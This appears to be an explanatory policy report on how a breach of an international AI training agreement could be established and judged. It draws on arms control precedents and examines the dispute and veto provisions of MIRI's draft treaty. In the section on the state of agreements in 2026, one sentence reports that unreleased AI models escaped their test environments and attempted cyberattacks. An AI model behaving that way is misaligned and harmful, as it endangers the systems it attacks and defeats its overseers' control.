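# Deciding whether a country has broken an AI agreement: evidence, adjudication and contested findings

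## What is a finding of noncompliance, and which AI agreements would need one?

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision that a party to an international agreement has broken its obligations. Under some treaties, a group of member states makes that decision by vote. Examples are the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Other treaties have no such body, and each government judges its partners for itself, largely from its own intelligence.

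Nobody has yet had to decide whether a country broke an agreement on AI training, because no agreement with inspections of AI training is in force. The question has become practical because researchers and the heads of several AI companies now call for limits on how fast the most capable systems develop, and such limits would achieve little between rivals if neither could establish that the other had crossed them. Violations are harder to establish for AI than for missiles, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can count, because a forbidden training run uses ordinary-looking computers for some weeks and leaves the building looking the same afterwards.

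### What an AI agreement would limit

A model like those behind chatbots consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and *training* is the process that sets them. Software gives the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further on tasks that can be scored, such as programming problems. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Proposals to limit AI usually target these runs, because building a more capable model starts with one.

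*Inference* means running a finished model, whose weights no longer change, to do things such as answer a user's question. Inference and training can use the same chips in the same building, and an operator can switch between them with little visible change from outside, so the presence of AI chips in a data centre does not by itself show which is taking place. The boundary is also blurry, because training on scored tasks consists largely of running the model to produce attempts.

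A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and computing speed in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that they write them as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run or may not carry it out. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer must notify the European Commission and normally takes on extra duties. Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before the model exists and can be tested. But FLOP are only a proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold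 gradually lets through more capable models. A threshold also needs rules about what to count, such as whether to include abandoned attempts or the FLOP an older model used to generate training data for the new one. Without such rules, two governments could agree on every fact about a run and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold.

*AI chips* are processors that do many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H200 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. One H200 would need more than 3,000 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, while 50,000 of them at full speed would need 23 days. In a real run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and if they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take 58 days. A count of the chips at a site therefore gives an upper limit on the training it can do. Counting the chips in a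 whole country is harder, particularly where there is more than one supplier. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because the country was building its own chip industry, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

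### From suspicion to decision

An invented case shows the usual stages. Northland, Southland and thirty other countries have signed a treaty that requires each of them to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it starts, and bans all runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A technical secretariat, the treaty's permanent expert staff, collects data and carries out inspections. A governing council of member states votes on compliance. Southland has declared a data centre with 50,000 H200-class chips and told the secretariat that the site is used only for inference.

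*Monitoring* is routine. The secretariat receives the site's electricity readings every month, and Northland watches with its own satellites and signals interception, methods that arms control lawyers call national technical means. The next stage is an *anomaly*, an observation that does not fit the declaration. For ten weeks the site's power use stays flat day and night, although a site that serves Southland's own users should draw less while they sleep. Nobody has made an accusation yet, because the customers might live in many time zones, or the operator might run other work during the quiet hours.

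Northland sends a *clarification request*, a formal question with a deadline for the answer. Southland replies before the deadline that the site was running climate simulations at night. A better-documented reply could have settled the matter. The system can work only if most anomalies are resolved at this stage, because inspections are expensive and use up goodwill.

Northland is not satisfied and asks for an *inspection*. Southland lets the inspectors in under managed access, meaning rules that let them check the site while the host shields unrelated secrets. They find records of a single training job that lasted the full ten weeks, but the logs showing how heavily the chips were used are missing. Southland says a routine clean-up deleted them.

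The inspectors now write a *technical finding*, the facts they report before anyone decides whether those facts amount to a breach. In ten weeks, or about 6 million seconds, 50,000 chips running at full speed would have done 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed they would have done 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the reporting threshold, and at 30 per cent 0.9 × 10²⁶, which is below it. The secretariat reports only this range and the missing logs.

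The council has to decide from the range whether Southland broke the agreement, and a decision that it did is a *finding of noncompliance*. Southland insists that the chips ran at 30 per cent and that it owed nobody a report. Before they can vote sensibly, the members need to know how certain they must be (the standard of proof) and which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive (the burden of proof). Further measurement will not settle either point. The members are also governments, with alliances and trade to consider. Whatever they do next is the *response*, which could be a demand for a corrected report, closer monitoring, a referral to the UN Security Council, or nothing.

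Actual disputes are less orderly than this. Clarification can go on for years alongside repeated inspections, and a government that trusts its own intelligence can go straight from the anomaly to a public accusation.

### Reporting failures, open questions and broken limits

Suppose newspapers in Northland call the affair a secret training run. That phrase conflates three problems that require different evidence. A *reporting failure* means a party did not declare something it was required to. A *substantive breach* means it did something the agreement forbids, here a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. An *unresolved question* means the evidence fits both a breach and an innocent explanation, and the party has not cleared it up.

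The chip count shows that even at full speed the site could have done only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks, less than a third of the forbidden amount. The inspectors can therefore rule out a substantive breach without the missing logs, provided that no other site took part in the run. Whether there was a reporting failure is still unresolved. Southland also told Northland something untrue about climate simulations, which makes every other member more suspicious but doesn't change the estimate of how much computation the site could have done.

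A reporting failure is still a breach, but how much it matters depends on the reason for it, and a clerk's mistake can leave the same paperwork as the first step of a concealment. An unresolved question is not a breach unless the treaty has a rule that covers it. The treaty could, for example, require every operator to keep its chip logs for two years. Southland would then be in breach for deleting them, whatever the chips had been doing, and the council could base its decision on a fact that is easy to prove. Such a rule would also catch honest operators with sloppy records.

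### Where AI agreements stood in December 2026

Much of the recent pressure for limits came from inside the AI companies. In July 2026 employees published an open letter asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace. Their calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) recount in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

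These are appeals, and they don't set a rule that someone could break, which is the first thing a finding needs. Leicht points out that the industry has not agreed whether "paced" development would mean a cap on what models can do, a limit on computing power, or a rule about how companies divide resources between running current models and building new ones. Somebody would then have to judge compliance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access to models and logs, and Leicht adds government agencies and mutual investigation by competitors as possibilities. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and thinks it is unclear what is technically possible.

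Leicht argues that once the companies agree on a standard, the government would have to write it into law so that none of them defects. That law would give an American authority a definite rule to enforce against companies, but it would not give the United States or China a way to judge a training run in the other country.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has embraced a shared limit. Leicht reports that President Trump had indicated by mid-September that he was not interested in pacing. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Goldstein and Salib say China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

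At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China published its own version, which differs slightly from the American one, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by printing them side by side. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The Chinese text also uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to the new name. These differences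 are harmless, but if an agreement limited training, two mismatched texts would give each side its own account of what it had promised.

The incident channel is the closest the dialogue comes to a stage in the procedure described above, but the resemblance is weak. Bessent has described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In a clarification request, by contrast, one party questions the other about something the other may wish to hide, and sets a deadline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds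 Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said there that the two countries should work to prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. Reuters reported that Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also said that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

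Those are two different obligations. A drone that picks its own target would violate the first, but probably not the second unless the strike counted as major. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The promise would also be hard to check from outside, because the evidence of who or what made a decision is in the other side's command system.

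The remaining new text is a multilateral agreement, signed by twenty-nine countries in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) announced the signing in one sentence and did not mention inspections, limits on training or a power to rule against a member. A permanent organisation could acquire such powers later, but its name suggests that its purpose is cooperation rather than enforcement.

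None of the pacing calls or announcements by Washington and Beijing lets anyone decide that a country is in breach, and there is no public sign that the Shanghai organisation will be able to. If the United States came to believe tomorrow that China had let an AI system launch a major strike, it could say so in public and China could deny it. Neither would have an agreed text to cite, or anyone to take the dispute to under the Shenzhen understanding. Two longer texts cover in more detail how parties would review one another. They are the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

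## Who decides that a country has broken an arms control treaty?

Arms control treaties have mostly left governments to decide whether a country has broken them. In treaties between two states, each usually judges the other and takes its complaints to a joint commission. Treaties with many members tend to have their own inspectors and a council of states that votes on what the inspectors report. Some treaties also provide for a court or an arbitrator, and several make the UN Security Council the final step. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the accused government denies the violation.

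### Rivals who judge each other

In 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials met privately to discuss compliance and either side could raise any ambiguous situation. Each side chose what information to supply, and the commission had no inspectors and no power to rule on compliance. Two later commissions followed the same model: the Special Verification Commission of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

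Under this design, one government's intelligence agencies notice a suspicious activity, and its officials decide among themselves whether the treaty allows it. They then raise it with the other government, through diplomats or in the commission. The other government explains the activity, denies it, or quietly changes what it is doing. If the complaining government is still dissatisfied, it makes its own finding and chooses whether to publish it, retaliate or withdraw from the treaty. If Northland and Southland had signed a two-party treaty, Northland would have been the complainant, investigator and judge.

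This can work well on small matters. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid them from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States certified from 2017 data that Russia was complying with New START, but still raised questions about implementation in the commission. Russia had questions too, and neither country had to accuse the other in public to get an answer.

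How useful a commission is depends on how much the two governments want it to work. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the Standing Consultative Commission between 1981 and 1985, while allegations in the press that the Soviets were cheating made it harder to hold useful talks there.

### How the United States words its verdicts

American law requires the President to report to Congress every year on whether other countries, and the United States itself, have kept their arms control promises. The State Department writes the report using evidence from the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence must concur, and the department consults the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

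The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines the terms used in its findings. A "violation" is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's legal obligations. A "compliance concern" means that the government has reason to suspect a breach but has not made a determination because the facts or the law are uncertain. For promises that are not legally binding, the department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". If the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is only a political promise, an American complaint about it would be an adherence finding.

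The department used this scale in the 2025 edition. It found that North Korea was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. On Burma, it wrote that the evidence "does not support a conclusion" of a violation in 2024, but that it remained concerned about past nuclear work. It also found that the United States had complied with all its obligations.

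The US State Department's compliance report usefully separates suspected violations from determined ones, and few governments publish anything comparable. But the department's definitions don't specify how certain it must be before it calls a concern a violation, and some findings appear only in secret annexes. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the department assigned blame in an earlier edition while offering little evidence. Readers who don't already trust American intelligence have little evidence they can check.

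### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It allowed missiles with the same ranges on ships and aircraft, and the parties could test those from land if they used a fixed launcher reserved for testing. Inspections under the treaty ended in May 2001, and after that each side relied mainly on its own intelligence.

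Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the fullest public account of what followed. American officials did not treat the first tests as a breach, because the missile might have been meant for ships or aircraft. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, later explained that they changed their minds because of two sets of tests. Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was lawful for a naval weapon, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which was lawful for a short-range one. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a ground-launched missile of forbidden range. The accusation therefore depended on both sets of tests having used the same missile, and the United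 States did not publish its evidence for that.

The administration told Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile. Russia complained that it had received no details. The State Department answered that it had privately supplied "more than enough information", including the launcher chassis's designation, the manufacturers' names and the test coordinates. The United States made the name 9M729 public in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres.

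Either party could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, and the other had to attend. The United States called one for November 2016, the first in 13 years (Reif 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*), and another for December 2017. Neither meeting made visible progress on the missile.

Russia had three accusations of its own, and each turned on a definition:

- *Target missiles.* The United States tested its missile defences against rockets that flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia called them banned missiles. The Americans replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages in research, and that these had never carried weapons.
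- *Armed drones.* The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift, and Russia argued that this covered armed drones. The Americans answered that a drone comes back and can fly again.
- *The MK-41 launcher.* This launcher fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, and the United States had installed a version on land in Romania for missile defence. Russia called it a banned launcher. The Americans said that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk, and that it would count as banned only if it launched a ground-launched cruise missile.

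The drone complaint fitted the wording of the definition better than its evident purpose. The launcher complaint was stronger, because outsiders could not see the difference in software and the treaty did not require a visible difference. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based MK-41, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said that the system was not the one in Romania, but the test showed that a land-based MK-41 could do what Russia had feared. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, had already judged that the United States was on the verge of a violation.

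The two sets of accusations needed different bodies to judge them, and the treaty provided neither. A court could have settled whether the treaty covered American drones, since nobody disputed that they existed or what they did. An independent inspectorate might have narrowed the dispute over the 9M729, which was about a fact.

A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that the commission arrange a technical exhibition of the missile. In January 2019 Russia offered to display it if the Americans would demonstrate that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted, as it had in late 2017, that Russia eliminate the whole missile system. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew. Her objection was fair for a display of a closed canister, which Russia staged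 for foreign military attachés later that month. A closer examination might have helped, because the treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before its fuel ran out, which inspectors could have estimated if they knew its fuel load and weight.

The NATO allies came closest to acting as a jury on whether Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In October 2018 they called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment", and in December they concluded that Russia was in violation. By then President Trump had already announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it did so on 2 August 2019.

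Better evidence came later, from the war in Ukraine. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), Ukrainian officials counted 23 launches of the 9M729 between August and October 2025, and a military source said that one launched on 5 October flew more than 1,200 kilometres. It hit a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Two outside assessments, reported in Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026), concluded from photographs that the debris very probably came from this missile. The American accusation was very probably right, although the distance figure comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. Evidence of this kind became public more than a decade after the first tests and six years after the treaty ended.

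### The Krasnoyarsk radar

An earlier dispute, over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, ended when the Soviet Union admitted a violation. The treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It required each side to place its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to run a nationwide defence. In July 1983 the United States detected a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia.

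The American representative told his Soviet counterpart in the Standing Consultative Commission that the Siberian radar violated the ABM treaty. The Soviet Union answered that the station was for tracking spacecraft. A classified American analysis, described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, concluded that it could not do that job. The argument went on for years. In August 1988 a meeting to review the treaty broke up, and the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States also threatened to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough under treaty law to let the other side suspend or end the agreement.

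To save face, the Soviet government put the station under the Academy of Sciences and offered compromises, all of which Washington refused. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the Americans were as determined to extract an admission as the Soviets were to avoid one. Soviet officials preparing for a summit had privately considered, as a last resort, dismantling the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

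In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. In October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation of ABM", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Dismantling began in the spring of 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

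Each dispute had a joint commission, but neither commission settled it. The radar was 30 storeys high and could not move. Its location was a large part of the offence, so the United States could argue from facts that the Soviet Union could not hide. Gorbachev also wanted a treaty on strategic arms and could blame the radar on his predecessors. The 9M729 was small and mobile, and its range was not visible from outside. Putin's government had developed it, and Russian officials had complained about the INF Treaty's limits since at least 2007. When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited China's absence from the treaty as well as Russia's violation, which gave Moscow less reason to give way. An AI data centre would be hard to hide, like the radar, but the size of a training run inside it would be hard to see from outside, like the missile's range.

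### Who inspects, in 99 cases

Two countries can monitor each other, but this becomes unwieldy when a treaty has many members. A database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, shows how often treaties have relied on different kinds of inspector. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, took 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015 and sorted them by who did the inspecting. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, also published counts for 99 mechanisms from the database, but attributed them to 31 agreements.

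Of the 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral treaties, 58 (95 per cent) had the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 in multilateral treaties, 20 did so, and the other 18 (47 per cent) used an institution. The treaty created that institution in about ten cases and used an existing one in about eight. Institutions ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which follow up a suspicion. They used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties did. All ten clauses that forbade interference with national technical means were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment.

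Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that many governments find mutual inspection hard to coordinate, and that a neutral secretariat is harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Both explanations are plausible, but cross-tabulated counts can't test them. Treaties with many mechanisms count more heavily in the figures, and since the important bilateral treaties were mostly between Washington and Moscow, the 95 per cent may partly reflect the relationship between those two governments. The figures also cover who inspects, which can differ from who decides whether a country has broken the treaty. Drawing on the same database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, while Chennery and colleagues recommend beginning with bilateral arrangements and preparing an international body for later.

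Many agreements have no independent check. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of regulated weapons had no oversight.

### Councils that vote on an inspectors' report

The IAEA and the OPCW separate the people who establish the facts from the governments that decide whether those facts amount to a violation. Their councils have different voting rules, and both can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

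| | IAEA Board of Governors | OPCW Executive Council | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 | 41 | 15 |
| Votes needed | More for than against, with at least 24 members present | 28 (two-thirds of all members) | 9, with no veto from the five permanent members |
| Main rules | IAEA Statute, Articles VI and XII.C | Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles VIII, IX and XII | UN Charter, Article 27 |

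An IAEA case usually starts with an inconsistency. Inspectors call a minor one a "discrepancy", for example when a plant's records do not match what they see. If it involves enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, it becomes a possible "anomaly" and they report it to the Director General. Refusing access also counts as an anomaly. The state first has a chance to explain, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, by Olli Heinonen, who used to run the agency's inspections.

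If the explanation fails, Article XII.C of the Statute sets out the procedure. Inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to remedy the noncompliance and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can take these steps together or one at a time, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes.

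Under the Statute the Board "shall" report noncompliance, but under the model safeguards agreement, the template for the contracts that states sign with the agency, it "may" report when the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material. Heinonen concludes that in practice the Board has discretion. This discretion affects how many cases end in a formal finding. Heinonen lists eight cases that came before the Board up to 2020, while VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, counts six cases of noncompliance. The difference is South Korea and Egypt, whose undeclared nuclear work came before the Board without leading to a formal finding.

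The IAEA's Statute sets out how members join the Board of Governors, which judges whether a country has complied. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, elects the rest for two-year terms. Thirteen of the 35 seats are designated, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), so the leading nuclear states rarely leave the Board. Article VI gives every Board member one vote and makes no exception for a member whose own conduct is in question.

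The Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but it has no authority to decide whether the state has met all its obligations under the NPT, such as the promise not to seek nuclear weapons. The equivalent in the Southland case would be ruling on the missing records and the undeclared run without having to prove what the run was for. This makes findings easier to reach, but someone else has to decide the question that most worries other governments.

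Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can ask it for clarification, directly or through the Executive Council, and the suspected state must answer within ten days. If that does not settle the matter, the first state can request an inspection by the OPCW's technical secretariat. The Director General sends the inspectors' report to the Council, which considers whether the inspected state has complied. The Council can ask that state to correct the situation by a deadline and refer the case to the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members. The Conference can suspend a state's rights, by two-thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. Either body can take a grave case to the United Nations.

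The majority rule can determine whether a finding passes. An abstention in the IAEA Board is neutral, but in the OPCW Council it has the same effect as a vote against. In September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Under the OPCW's rule, a council of 35 would have needed 24 votes, so the resolution would have failed by one. The IAEA's rule stops a minority from blocking a finding, but it also allows a few votes to pass one if most members abstain, and the accused country can then point out how few members voted for it.

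The main advantage of a council over a joint commission is that the accused country cannot block a decision by denying the charge. The inspectors also do not work for the accuser. They still depend partly on governments for leads, because the IAEA has no intelligence service to find hidden sites. Governments cast the votes, so they may fail to act on a sound technical finding, or they may argue about the investigators instead, as happened after the chemical attacks in Syria.

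### Courts, arbitrators and the Security Council

A court or arbitrator would hear both sides, decide on legal argument and publish reasons, but arms control treaties give courts and arbitrators only a small role. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a dispute between a state and the agency can go to three arbitrators, one named by each side and the third chosen by those two. But if the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, the state cannot take that finding to arbitration. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

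It is hard to get a ruling from the International Court of Justice. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued nuclear-armed states there for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three without considering the merits, because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Courts are suited to arguments over definitions, like the one about drones, but they are a poor place to weigh satellite and signals intelligence that a government will not show to the other side.

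Of the bodies described here, only the Security Council can respond to a breach with binding sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), and a member can complain directly to the Council. The IAEA Board can report a finding of noncompliance to the Council, and it can also notify the Council of questions about international peace and security. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board concluded in a 2005 resolution on Iran that the facts supported both.

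The UN Security Council rarely rules on whether a state has broken a treaty, because its main concern is threats to peace. It came closest in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, when all fifteen members voted that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of disarmament obligations the Council itself had imposed after the Gulf War. Any of the five permanent members can block most decisions, and they include the United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would most need to bind.

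Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could notify the UN Security Council of significant non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. In effect, the accusers had decided the case themselves, without a majority or an independent ruling. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

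## Who would decide under the AI agreements proposed so far?

Most proposals for AI agreements cover chips and thresholds in far more detail than who would rule on a breach. The main exception is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes a council, a technical staff and a dispute procedure. Under this draft, the United States and China would judge every case, including any case against either of them, and either could block a ruling by withholding consent.

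The draft exists in two versions. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and is on the book's website. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rewrote it around the two leading AI powers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both versions would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

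### A council of two

The November agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than developers used for some leading models of mid-2025. Any country could join, but members would not have equal power.

The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and could admit others later. It would approve inspections of suspected sites, appoint the Director-General, set policy and the budget, and judge disputes. All of its "proactive" decisions would need consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, the technical secretariat, would receive each country's register of chips, revise technical definitions, coordinate inspections, and collect reports from governments and whistleblowers. Either Council member could veto a decision by the Technical Body.

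The other parties have no vote on any of these decisions. They can raise concerns, ask for an inspection, attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council can ignore. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that power over the agreement should match "the underlying geopolitical realities" and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve a change.

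Under the two-member design, a declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If either refuses, the run cannot start.

### How a complaint would proceed

Article XI sets out the same dispute steps in both versions. Suppose Northland and Southland are the two Council members, and Northland's satellites find an undeclared data centre in Southland. Northland notifies Southland and informs the Director-General and the Council at the same time. Southland must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain the site within five days.

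The notes on If Anyone Builds It explain that the drafters cut the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit to five because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five days may be too long. A site with 50,000 H200-class chips, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, so Southland could finish a forbidden run before its acknowledgement was due.

If Northland is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying" the matter, and it can request an inspection. The Council supplies any relevant information it holds and can tell the Technical Body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a settlement.

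If the Council decides that Southland broke the agreement, it can impose more monitoring or tighter restrictions, require Southland to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's own decision and provides no appeal.

### The accused member's veto

Southland has a seat on the Council that would judge its compliance. Article X requires the Council's consensus for every on-demand inspection, so Southland can block an inspection of its own site by voting no. Neither Article III nor the articles on inspections and disputes require an accused member to withdraw from the decision.

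On the natural reading of the agreement, the Council cannot find Southland in breach unless Southland agrees. Article III requires consensus for "proactive" decisions and does not define the word, so a lawyer could argue that a ruling on a past breach is reactive and does not need consensus. But the agreement has no other voting rule for such a ruling, and MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes the Council as governing by "unanimous consensus".

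According to the same summary, the Council may act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and Indonesia, but not in a case against the United States or China. A Council member could protect itself or an ally, as permanent members do in the UN Security Council. Every other country would face two judges that could take away its chips, and would have no vote on who those judges were.

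The veto also extends to reviews of protective action. Article XII allows a party to take such action on "credible evidence" without waiting for a ruling, and the Council reviews afterwards whether it was necessary and proportionate. If Northland sabotaged Southland's data centre, Northland could block a finding that it had gone too far. The parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's conditions, but if Northland used its veto, nobody could rule on whether the sabotage had met them.

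Either power can therefore stop a declared training run by refusing to approve it, but a refusal can also block a finding about a secret run. This makes the agreement strictest with governments that ask for permission, which are the ones least likely to be cheating.

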